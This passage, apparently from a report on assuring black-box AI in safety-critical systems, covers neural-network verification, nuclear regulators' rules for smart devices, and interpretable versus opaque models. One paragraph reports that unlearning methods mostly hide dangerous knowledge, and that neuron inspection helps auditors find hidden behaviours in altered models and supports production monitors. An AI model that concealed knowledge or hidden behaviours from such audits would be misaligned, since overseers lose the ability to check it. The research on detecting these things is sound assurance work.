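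Some researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026), a news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Hilton and Cammarata may be counting different things, since a label for every neuron would not explain how billions of neuron outputs combine into one answer.

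That second task gets harder as models grow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations at each step and raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word fragment, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

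These results describe typical cases, but an assessor must also consider rare ones. A 2.9% rise in average error could come from slightly worse performance everywhere or from complete failure in a few unusual situations. A description that predicts a neuron's firing 95% of the time is an impressive scientific result, but it is far less precise than what a reviewer can learn by reading a line of braking code.

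Interpretability may help more with innocuity, the requirement that everything nobody asked for is harmless. Developers sometimes train a language model further to try to make it forget dangerous knowledge, and an operator might accept the model on that basis. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* examined such models and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who only asked the models questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Examining neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviours in altered models, though neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

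Two leading interpretability teams have moved towards such practical uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on more immediate problems. Anthropic's team, which had long aimed at a full account of how networks work, now concentrates on research that could help safety within about 18 months, partly because outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Lindsey writes that tools for reading activations already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An assurance case could cite such a monitor as an extra layer, but not as the basis for its main claim.

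### What a proof about a network covers

Formal verification can give much stronger evidence. A tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the range. It either completes the proof, finds an input that breaks the property, or runs out of time. A completed proof covers untested inputs, which is the main advantage of inspection over testing.

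The best-known early example concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

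Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total or zero, whichever is larger. If we knew which neurons output zero, the network would reduce to linear equations. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so no computer can try them all. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues adapted a standard method for solving linear problems so that it splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that the networks they checked would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For another property, the tool found a case where a network gave the wrong advice.

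Many newer tools work by carrying ranges through the network. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and b between 0.1 and 0.2. Its output must then lie between

2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues through the last one. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for any other, the proof is complete. The ranges usually grow too wide after several layers, because the simple version ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. The tool then divides the inputs into smaller ranges and tries again.

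An annual competition compares these tools on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams attempted 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, say the competition aims to compare scalability and speed objectively. Earlier rounds included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, some 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Whether a proof succeeds also depends on how much of the input can vary, and a tool may finish quickly when ten pixels can vary but never finish when all of them can. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion weights, and Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with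 Foundation Models*, say that verifying large general-purpose models poses severe problems of both scale and specification.

The specification problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. An ACAS Xu network receives quantities that already have a meaning, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as limits on the inputs. A camera network receives pixels. The property that researchers usually prove about such a network starts from one photograph and says that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε:

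|xᵢ − xᵢ⁰| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where x⁰ is the original photograph and x is any altered version.

A proof might allow each pixel in a grey 100-by-100 image of a pedestrian to change by up to two shades either way. Each pixel then has five possible values, so the proof covers 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, or about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰. No test could cover that many, but a person would see the same photograph in all of them. If the pedestrian turns sideways or steps behind a signpost, many pixels change by far more than two shades, and the proof no longer applies. To prove that a network recognises pedestrians, somebody would first have to write the missing specification, a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

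Engineers can make a vision network easier to verify by shrinking its input, but the shrinking step then needs its own evidence. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a network that helps keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Its creators kept it very small so that they could analyse it with a verification tool called Marabou. They reduced each picture from 32,768 pixels to 128 numbers by cutting it into boxes and averaging the 16 brightest pixels in each. A proof about the 128 numbers would not show whether they still held the information needed to find the centre line, so an assessor would need separate evidence about that step.

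### Records of how the network was made

Learning assurance is a method of controlling how developers produce a network. It is the approach of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), set out in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It does not amount to definitive guidance, and EASA has since put forward detailed specifications for comment. Applied to the railway's obstacle detector, the process would run roughly as follows:

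1. The developers state the requirements and the operating domain, such as line speeds, weather, light and camera type.
2. They collect and label images, check that these are correct and cover the domain, and set some aside for the final tests.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures of success, and record why.
4. They train the network.
5. They test it on the images they set aside, and check that small changes in input or training do not upset its answers.
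6. They convert it to run on the train's own computer, which may involve rounding its weights.
7. They repeat the tests on the converted version, because the conversion may have changed some answers.
8. They check the result against the original requirements, and somebody independent checks the data and the learning process.

These records show an assessor which conditions the data covered, whether anybody trained the network on its test data, and whether the version installed on the train is the one that passed. Gaps in the data can also warn of failures. Paul and colleagues report that a runway network trained only on morning pictures had an error score of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night.

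Good coverage doesn't guarantee good learning, however. Another network was trained on all four conditions, and a quarter of its 179,327 training pictures showed night. Its error score was still 15.7 at night, against 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. Tests revealed this weakness, which records of a balanced data set would not have shown. All the pictures also came from a flight simulator and showed a single runway, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of how the network would perform at other airports or with a real camera.

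Conventional software standards also rely on process records, but those records include a trace from each requirement to the code that meets it. For a network, the nearest equivalent is a requirement on the data. One of the runway requirements is that the training data include all known harmless variations that could affect the output. A reviewer can check whether the data include them, but cannot conclude from this that the network handles them correctly. The requirement also does not cover variations nobody knew about.

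A good development process can justify less prior confidence in a neural network than in conventional software. Inspected software may contain no faults, but Paul and colleagues accept that a network used in an open-ended environment will sometimes give a wrong answer to a normal input, however well its developers trained it. Process evidence could therefore support, at most, a claim that the network's failure rate is low. Assessors would need a long record of similar networks in service to know how low.

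### Overarching Properties on a runway

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA are considering another approach for software that existing standards do not suit. The applicant argues that the product has three Overarching Properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. These resemble the three verification tasks that Bloomfield and Rushby set out for conventional systems. The approach does not prescribe how to show that the product has each property, so an applicant can use different evidence for a network than for ordinary code.

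In a research report for the FAA, Paul and colleagues tried this on the runway system. They assumed its failure could be catastrophic, which puts it at design assurance level A. In their design, three cameras feed three networks, each behind a filter that should reject unusual images. The flight management system compares the three results and steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

The applicant must establish intent by showing that the requirements and training data capture what the aircraft's users need, and correctness by testing the finished network with data its developers never saw. Innocuity was the hardest to show, because reviewers cannot trace a network's parts to requirements. Paul and colleagues instead list every way the network component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and require a safeguard against each. If the list is complete and the safeguards work, nothing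 inside the network can cause such an outcome, even if nobody knows what its parts do.

The argument is logically sound but depends on a complete list, and completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems, according to the report. Some safeguards must also be outside the network, because a network that gives a wrong position for a normal picture has no other information to reveal the mistake. The flight management system must therefore announce a failure when all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row.

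Three networks trained on the same images could make the same mistake at the same time. Comparing their outputs would not reveal this common-cause failure, because the outputs would agree. Paul and colleagues offer the three-way design only as a simple illustration, and they leave open how to estimate a network's failure probability, how to test whether data are representative and how to recognise an unusual image. Without those answers, an applicant has a clear list of what to show, but not yet the evidence to show it at level A.

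### Where should the assurance rest?

The runway study began with the network and ended by placing requirements on the system around it. Engineers disagree about how far this shift should go. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to assure the AI component itself through careful training, analysis, testing and internal safeguards. They prefer a "dependability" perspective, in which developers assume little about the component and surround it with simpler parts that people can inspect.

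They think nobody understands such components well enough to assure them directly, and they regard proposals for AI with mathematical safety guarantees as speculative. They also report a criticism that trustworthiness work often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence people need. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that even a proved property of a model is useful in practice only when somebody connects it to what the whole system must do. A wrong label does not in itself hurt anyone, and safety requirements concern objects, distances and movements.

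The other side has a strong argument in perception. A conventional program can check whether a valve command is within limits, but a guard that checks whether a car's AI has missed a pedestrian must also detect pedestrians, which will probably require AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and conclude that both perspectives are needed. They propose layers of guards, in which each guard that uses AI is backed by a simpler or different one, and the last is conventional. The surrounding system also needs a clear definition of an unsafe state to determine when to intervene. It is easier to define this for an aircraft leaving the centre line than for a misleading summary of control-room alarms.

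Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether something simpler than the AI can recognise the danger. If it can, as with a limit on speed or distance from the centre line, the evidence favours resting the main safety claim on the surrounding system, because none of the available tools or records can show that a network's failure rate is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. When nothing simpler can recognise the danger, part of the claim has to rest on the network. Testing, partial proofs and training records are then all necessary, even though they support only a modest reliability figure.

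Zheng and colleagues suggest dividing the work in such cases between the network and conventional software. The network turns camera images into an explicit list of objects, with positions and a measure of uncertainty, and the conventional software plans from that list. A written contract states the conditions under which the list should be reliable, and the network must be able to report "unknown". Engineers can then verify the planning software in the ordinary way, but they still cannot verify the list. If the network leaves out a pedestrian without reporting any uncertainty, the planner can work correctly and still compute a path through the place where the person is standing.

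## How have regulators accepted other components they could not see into?

Nuclear operators were buying components whose inner workings they could not see long before anyone proposed adding neural networks. Pressure transmitters, relays and valve positioners used to be analogue or electromechanical. Manufacturers now sell "smart" versions that contain a small computer, whose program is usually a trade secret. The older kinds are becoming hard to find.

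*Computer Based Safety Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-046, 2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes smart devices as having limited functions that the buyer can adjust slightly but cannot add to. ONR still treats them as computer systems, so an operator has to justify one on the same principles as a system built specially for the plant.

The main difficulty is getting the evidence. According to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, suppliers want to protect their intellectual property, may not want anyone to find flaws, and have little reason to spend time on the small nuclear market. There can also be a lot of code to examine. One smart sensor contained 16,000 lines for its main function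 and another 100,000 for communicating over a plant network.

ONR still expects operators to obtain the evidence. This often requires a commercial contract and a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Regulatory Expectations for the Justification of COTS Components in the UK* (Parkes, 2022), an ONR inspector's presentation on commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) products.

### The two legs

An operator's case for a smart device has two parts. The first, production excellence, is evidence that the manufacturer followed accepted design standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. The second, independent confidence building, is an assessment of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. They examine the final software, check the design process and assess the tests, using different methods from the manufacturer's where they can. Extra strength in one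 part may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both have to be sound.

Neither leg is enough alone. Drawing on experience of assessing nuclear equipment at the consultancy Adelard, Guerra and Sheridan (2014) point out in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* that good methods do not guarantee a good product, and that it is often infeasible to show how a prescribed method affects the failure rate. Checks on the product, however, may miss faults that a careful manufacturer would have avoided.

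Suppose a power station wants to replace an old pressure transmitter with a smart one. Because the manufacturer designed the new transmitter for general industry, the operator's assessors compare its development records with IEC 61508 and will probably find gaps. If the manufacturer has no formal staff training programme, the engineers' CVs and qualifications may be enough to show that this did little harm. A more serious gap, such as design documents that do not trace each requirement through development, requires what ONR terms a compensating activity. The manufacturer might improve the documents, if the underlying work was sound.

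Compensating activities have to address the particular weakness, and the operator has to justify the choice of activities. The operator also cannot count the same work twice. If assessors use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to fill a gap in the first leg, any static analysis in the second leg has to be suitably different, for example by using another tool.

The second leg can also cast doubt on the first. If the independent team finds many faults, similar ones may remain elsewhere, so the operator has to correct the known faults, re-examine the production process, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

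Guerra and Sheridan distinguish two kinds of instrument that lack development records. In one, the manufacturer worked carefully 20 years ago but has since lost the documents. Assessors may be able to compensate for the missing documents with code analysis, black-box tests and records of faults in service. In the other, the manufacturer never kept track of versions. Good test results are then weak evidence, because nobody can be sure they came from the version on sale.

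### What ONR expects at each class

British nuclear sites divide safety equipment into three classes, with class 1 the most important. The table combines ONR's limits on reliability claims, expressed as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), with its example of suitable independent checks for smart devices. ONR does not treat the list as definitive, and operators have to justify their own selection.

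| Class | Usual claim (pfd) | Best claim with a stronger case | Independent checks | If the source code is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | Tests of the device and its installation, maintenance records, prior use, the manufacturer's reputation, analysis of hardware failures | May be acceptable if the other evidence is broad |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | All the above, plus static and dynamic analysis of the code, a desk review of the code, and certification | Statistical testing may serve once all reasonably practicable attempts to get the code have failed |
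| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | All the above, plus statistical testing, an independent functional safety assessment, and a review of the software tools | ONR names no substitute |

Operators should make reasonable efforts to get the source code at every class. If they get it at class 3, ONR expects them to analyse it as far as is practicable. The analysis gets deeper from class 3 to class 1. A design review may be enough at class 3. At class 2, assessors may also trace how control and data flow through the program, and at class 1 they add formal inspections and checks for run-time errors.

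The class 1 checks for smart devices extend only to SIL 3. ONR expects any claim of one failure in 10,000 demands to come from a SIL 4 system, so a device justified by these checks could not support that claim.

The class 2 rule comes closest to a written exception for a black box. ONR wants statistical testing to give 99% confidence. At class 2, that takes about 460 tests without a failure for a probability of failure on demand of one in 100, and about 4,600 for one in 1,000. The device has to start each test in the same state, and the method applies only to equipment that acts on demand.

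Even then, the exception covers only the code. The production excellence leg still applies, so the manufacturer has to show the assessors how it developed the device. A supplier who refuses all access would therefore probably fail at class 2, however well its product performed in tests. For a pfd of one in 100, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also recommends that an operator without the code should show that no conventional device or previously justified smart device could do the job.

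### Limits on what anyone may claim

ONR also caps reliability claims. Without the two-leg procedure, an operator should generally claim a pfd no better than about 0.3 for a computer-based system. ONR chose this figure so that claims of around 0.1, where the SIL scale begins, would clearly require the procedure. A system with a pfd of 0.3 handles seven demands in ten, so it cuts accident frequency by a factor of about three. Under this rule, an operator could claim at most that reduction for an AI component without a proper justification.

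The lowest failure rate that ONR considers justifiable to claim for any single computer-based safety system is one in 10,000 demands. Supporting that claim by statistical testing takes about 46,000 tests without failure at 99% confidence, or 30,000 at 95%. For models of a whole plant's risk, which use best estimates, 50% confidence may be enough, and that takes about 7,000 tests. ONR leaves open the possibility that better software engineering could one day support a stronger claim. The task force says that regulators must treat any stronger claim with extreme caution.

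An operator might try to get round the cap by combining several weak systems. If four systems each had a pfd of 0.1 and failed independently, the chance that all four would fail together would be

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

The task force forbids this argument because separate programs can share mistakes, and nobody can measure precisely the extent to which they do. ONR likewise limits the combined credit for low-integrity computer systems in one accident sequence to about 0.1, unless the operator treats them as full safety systems. ONR also expects one safety system to work without a computer where the most important functions need two different systems and the other uses a computer.

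### The 2026 common position

The 2026 edition of the common position states that its requirements "remain applicable" to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. It has no separate chapter on AI, so a neural network must meet rules written for conventional programs. The task force defines software to include all data that determine how a system carries out its calculations, which seems to cover a network's weights.

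The rules distinguish safety systems, which perform the most critical functions, from safety-related systems, whose correct behaviour is not essential to those functions. When an operator puts pre-existing software into a safety system, assessors must examine the final product as thoroughly as they would new software. If the specification or design details are missing, someone must reverse-engineer them from the finished program. Assessors independent of the supplier must also review the whole system.

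Two further requirements apply to pre-existing software in general. Its functions must be specified unambiguously, and the operator must verify that functions the plant does not need cannot be triggered and interfere with the ones it needs. The task force warns that meeting the rules for pre-existing software will often be harder than writing new software that meets the ordinary rules.

For safety related systems, tests and operating experience can sometimes make up for missing information. The operator first has to analyse what would happen if the system failed, and may argue for relaxed requirements if other equipment would detect the failure and correct its effects in time. A narrower concession covers smart sensors and actuators. If a full assessment is not feasible, the operator may rely on compensating evidence even for a safety system, but has to match that evidence to what is missing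 and to the ways the device could fail.

The task force counts operating experience only if the earlier installations used the same functions with the same range and pattern of inputs, and if the records identify the version. Even then, it accepts the experience as equivalent to extra testing, not as evidence of good design. Ten thousand trouble-free sensors in chemical plants would be little evidence that a sensor will work in a reactor if they measured different pressures or ran an earlier version of the program.

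The "shall" clauses in the common position express unanimous agreement among the members, but the document is not law and national rules may differ. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes part in the meetings and publishes the document as a technical reference without endorsing it for regulatory use.

### Commercial-grade dedication in the United States

American nuclear plants normally buy safety equipment from suppliers with an approved nuclear quality programme. Commercial-grade dedication lets them use an ordinary commercial product instead. Engineers identify the characteristics that the safety function depends on, such as a relay's switching time, and gather evidence that the product has them. The aim is reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function as well as one from a nuclear supplier.

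EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, developed a general procedure with a group of utilities. It offers four acceptance methods:

- special tests and inspections of the product
- a survey of the supplier's quality controls
- verification at the supplier's premises during manufacture
- a review of how the supplier or product has performed in the past.

According to the *Procurement Engineering Task Team FAQ* from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, the people carrying out the dedication provide evidence from one or more of these methods, and the responsible engineering organisation decides whether it amounts to reasonable assurance. As written, this is more flexible than the British procedure, which always requires both legs.

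The difference is smaller for digital products, because tests of the finished item reveal little about faults in its software. EPRI's *Guideline on Evaluation and Acceptance of Commercial Grade Digital Equipment* (1996) adapted dedication to these products, and the NRC accepted its method. According to slides published by Energiforsk, a Swedish energy research organisation, such a review covers the development process and the people involved, operating history, products returned under warranty, and whether failures leave the device in a safe or dangerous state. A British assessor would be familiar with much of this.

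The two countries have also considered how far a certificate can replace a buyer's own investigation. An NRC advisory committee has discussed guidance on using certification to IEC 61508 to support accepting commercial digital equipment. Parkes says that in Britain, information from an accredited test house may support the case for a low-integrity component, but the operator still has to examine the underlying evidence and decide whether it applies to the intended use. Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions, so certification may offer little help with AI for now.

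### How far the precedent extends to AI

Both systems suit an AI component that is opaque mainly because its supplier keeps secrets, because a contract can give assessors access to the records and fix the version used. The rule that compensating evidence must match the missing evidence also applies. Many road tests, for example, would not make up for training data with no pictures taken at night.

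The comparison becomes weaker once the supplier has handed everything over. A smart pressure transmitter has a simple job that engineers can specify completely. For each pressure, it should produce a certain signal within a certain time and accuracy. Assessors can check the code against that specification, and testers can calculate the right answer to every test. Nobody has a complete specification for a network that looks for people in camera images, so code review and testing have a weaker basis. According to Adelard, the lack of a complete specification and the network's opacity also make hazard analysis very difficult.

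An operator could, for example, carry out the static code analysis that ONR expects at class 1 and learn almost nothing about whether a neural network recognises people. The program that runs the network is often short and consists mostly of multiplications and additions. A tool could check that it never reads outside its allotted memory or gets stuck in a loop. The program would still pass these checks if someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, which would make the network useless.

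Reverse engineering has the same problem, because it can recover the written design behind a smart device, but a network's learned behaviour never had one. Interpretability research cannot yet provide an equivalent that meets the task force's standard.

Fixed functions also make smart devices easier to justify. An operator who does not need a transmitter's network link may be able to disable it and show that the remaining code cannot use it. Operators cannot reliably do the same with a language model's unneeded abilities.

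Some AI components are much closer to smart devices. One example is a small network that estimates one temperature from five other sensor readings and never changes after installation. Its inputs have a clear meaning, and engineers can use physics to calculate the right answer within some tolerance and can define the range of conditions the network will meet. Assessors could apply most of the two-leg procedure to it and might even prove some of its properties. Whether the precedent fits therefore depends more on whether somebody can specify a product's task than on whether the product contains AI.

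Regulators and their advisers have not settled how to treat the harder cases. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for ONR, says existing AI standards are too immature to provide a solid basis for assessment. It suggests research into how ONR should interpret or change its principles, including the two legs, and into replacing the legs with more detailed arguments about particular properties. This is in some tension with the task force's statement that the existing rules still apply, although the rules can apply and still give little guidance on how a learned component could satisfy them.

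ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) is more optimistic. ONR worked with other regulators and nuclear companies on two proposed uses of AI to interpret images, and found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation. British rules can accommodate new technology because they set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. But the finding is not a formal regulatory position, and ONR notes that few AI systems are in operational use at nuclear sites, particularly for safety-related functions.

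Assessors have evaluated new technology before a suitable standard existed. Guerra and Sheridan, in *Justification of an FPGA-Based System Performing a Category C Function*, describe a monitor built around programmable chips for a British gas-cooled reactor. It listened for knocking from the plugs that controlled the flow of coolant gas in the reactor's 332 fuel channels. The only international standard for such chips in nuclear plants covered the most critical functions, but the monitor's function was in the least critical category. The assessors combined requirements from several standards with direct claims about the monitor's behaviour and a search for known types of weakness. They concluded that such a search can disprove a safety claim but cannot be the only support for one. The monitor also received more scrutiny than usual for its category because the technology was new.

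The closest precedent for a large AI model may be the ordinary office computer. British assessors developed a method for systems that depend on parts nobody can justify directly, such as PCs running Microsoft Windows. Guerra and Sheridan explain that the assessors work out how Windows might fail, including by responding too slowly, and how each failure would affect the rest of the system. They do not try to show that Windows is reliable. They then judge the existing safeguards and, where these are too weak, recommend design changes or operating procedures. The method can justify a system despite an opaque component, but assessors typically use it only where the system is allowed to fail as often as once in ten demands.

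## Which reasons for an exception hold up?

An operator who wants an exception for a black-box AI component might argue that nothing else can do the job, that the component is safer than what it replaces, that safety does not depend on it, that an emergency leaves no time to inspect it, or that the supplier will not disclose how it works. Any of these can be true without giving the assessor any more evidence, so the test is what evidence each provides in place of inspection.

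### No inspectable component can do the job

A railway that wants a camera unit to find people on the track can argue for an exception because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels. The railway also has to assume that a machine must do the job and that the neural network does it well enough.

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes that black boxes are usually necessary. She calls it a myth that more accurate models must be less interpretable. She considers a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow what it does.

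Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American officials used in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone would be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, for a short list of rules that would do the same job. The result predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
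- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, the two methods had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms.

Rudin points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that simple rules can match a secret formula, but not that they can match a neural network nobody understands.

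Rudin's other evidence is more relevant. In a 2018 contest to predict credit defaults, the organisers asked for black boxes with explanations added, but interpretable models performed just as well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

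She also argues from theory that a limited set of data usually allows many different models of almost equal accuracy, and that the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This makes an accurate interpretable model plausible but does not guarantee one for any particular task.

Recent tests on tables of data mostly support her. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports 386 comparisons, in which a model that adds up a visible contribution from each column of the table was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the best black box. However, a large neural network helps set the weights for each prediction, and the visible contributions do not explain that step. The explainable boosting machine, an older and more transparent method, trailed the best black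 box by 1.4 to 5.1 points across four groups of tests.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports a smaller gap, at most 0.12 points on 55 datasets, but again both models share an opaque first stage. In *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable network did worse than XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on six of seven datasets, by at most 0.064 on a scale from zero to one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tried 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. An engineer would therefore have to try several, and the methods that enforce a simple structure took much longer to train.

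For tabular data, then, an operator should expect to find an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate as a black box. The small loss of accuracy may not matter much in a high-assurance setting. In one group of tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the best black box was wrong 12.8% of the time and their own interpretable model 14.4%. If every error counted as a failure, neither would meet even the weakest SIL 1 limit of one failure in ten demands.

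Images are harder, and Rudin accepts that deep neural networks brought large gains there. She describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. So far these have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. An assessor could see which comparison led to a wrong answer, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

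The railway's premise is therefore true for now, but it isn't evidence that the network is good enough. The railway might also remove the hazard by fencing the line or running trains more slowly. The argument is sound only if the operator has tried the alternatives, recorded the results and obtained separate evidence about the network. Rudin's suggested rule would help by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

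### The black box is safer than what it replaces

This argument is supported by evidence from a measured comparison. The philosopher Alex John London defends relying on such evidence in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trusting plausible explanations has also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

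London concludes that where people know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because choosing a simpler system over a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed.

London and Rudin agree more than this phrase suggests. Rudin says that people seldom have to give up accuracy for interpretability, whereas London is concerned with cases where they do. Both could accept an interpretable model that performed as well as a black-box one.

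The two sides differ over a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Its developers chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was right about deaths under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care most. He would limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on. This rule is reasonable, but someone first has to notice that the two tasks differ, which is easier when the weights are readable.

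Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that preferring an accurate black box could itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference, because the benefits of a medical system depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. A trial can settle this in a particular case if it measures patient outcomes as well as the system's accuracy, and London calls for such trials.

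London's argument does not extend easily to a reactor. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the causes well enough to explain their designs. Reactor protection is more like structural engineering, since engineers can use physics to set limits on temperature and pressure. Recognising people on a railway line is more like medicine, because the results were good before anyone could fully explain them.

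The size of the trial needed is another limit. Suppose the existing method fails in 1% of cases and the AI in 0.5%. A trial with two separate groups would need about 4,700 cases in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the existing method failed only once in 10,000 cases, detecting the same halving would take about 470,000 cases in each group. It is therefore easiest to prove that an AI is safer where the existing method fails often.

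### Hurricane forecasting

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) already uses a black-box model from Google DeepMind in work where lives are at stake. The company trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announces the release of the model's code and weights, so secrecy does not explain its opacity. The company says it is an "open research question" how the model makes such accurate forecasts from coarse data.

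In the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of where storms would go were as much as 30% better than the NHC's official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Official five-day forecasts in the Atlantic missed by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% improvement on that would be about 49 nautical miles.

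The 2025 figure comes from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the NHC's review of its own forecasts for the season. The center issues a forecast every six hours, covering 12 hours to five days ahead, and later checks each one against the storm's reconstructed path. The report covers 240 Atlantic forecasts and shows that DeepMind's model was slightly better than the official forecast up to three days ahead. The season had only 13 tropical storms, so these forecasts amount to far fewer than 240 independent tests.

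Published scores are valuable because everyone involved has an interest in the result. Google is promoting its model, and the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* tells the public that the official forecast is more skilful than any single model, which the NHC's own scores contradict for some forecast periods.

Recent evidence suggests that AI models trained on past weather can still forecast unprecedented weather well. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes outperformed leading physics-based systems on most variables, even for weather beyond local records. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for record heat. They attribute many earlier negative results to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts.

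However, success on one measure does not guarantee success on another. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared a DeepMind model with Europe's main physics-based system. The AI predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 more accurately, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. Local 10 reports that another AI model, from the European forecasting centre, predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple estimate from past climate.

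Forecasters can accept these weaknesses because they do not leave the decision to the model. Hogsett says that the NHC tested AI models before using them in operations, and that AI and physics-based models make different types of errors. A specialist compares the forecasts with live aircraft and satellite data. In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the NHC's operations chief warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. He adds that physics-based models supplied the baseline for training the AI, so the two types of model are not fully independent.

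Officials deciding whether to evacuate a town need a forecast that is accurate and does not change direction every six hours. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, but its early forecasts shifted repeatedly. A former NHC branch chief thought the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

Few of the features that make this reliance defensible are present in reactor protection.

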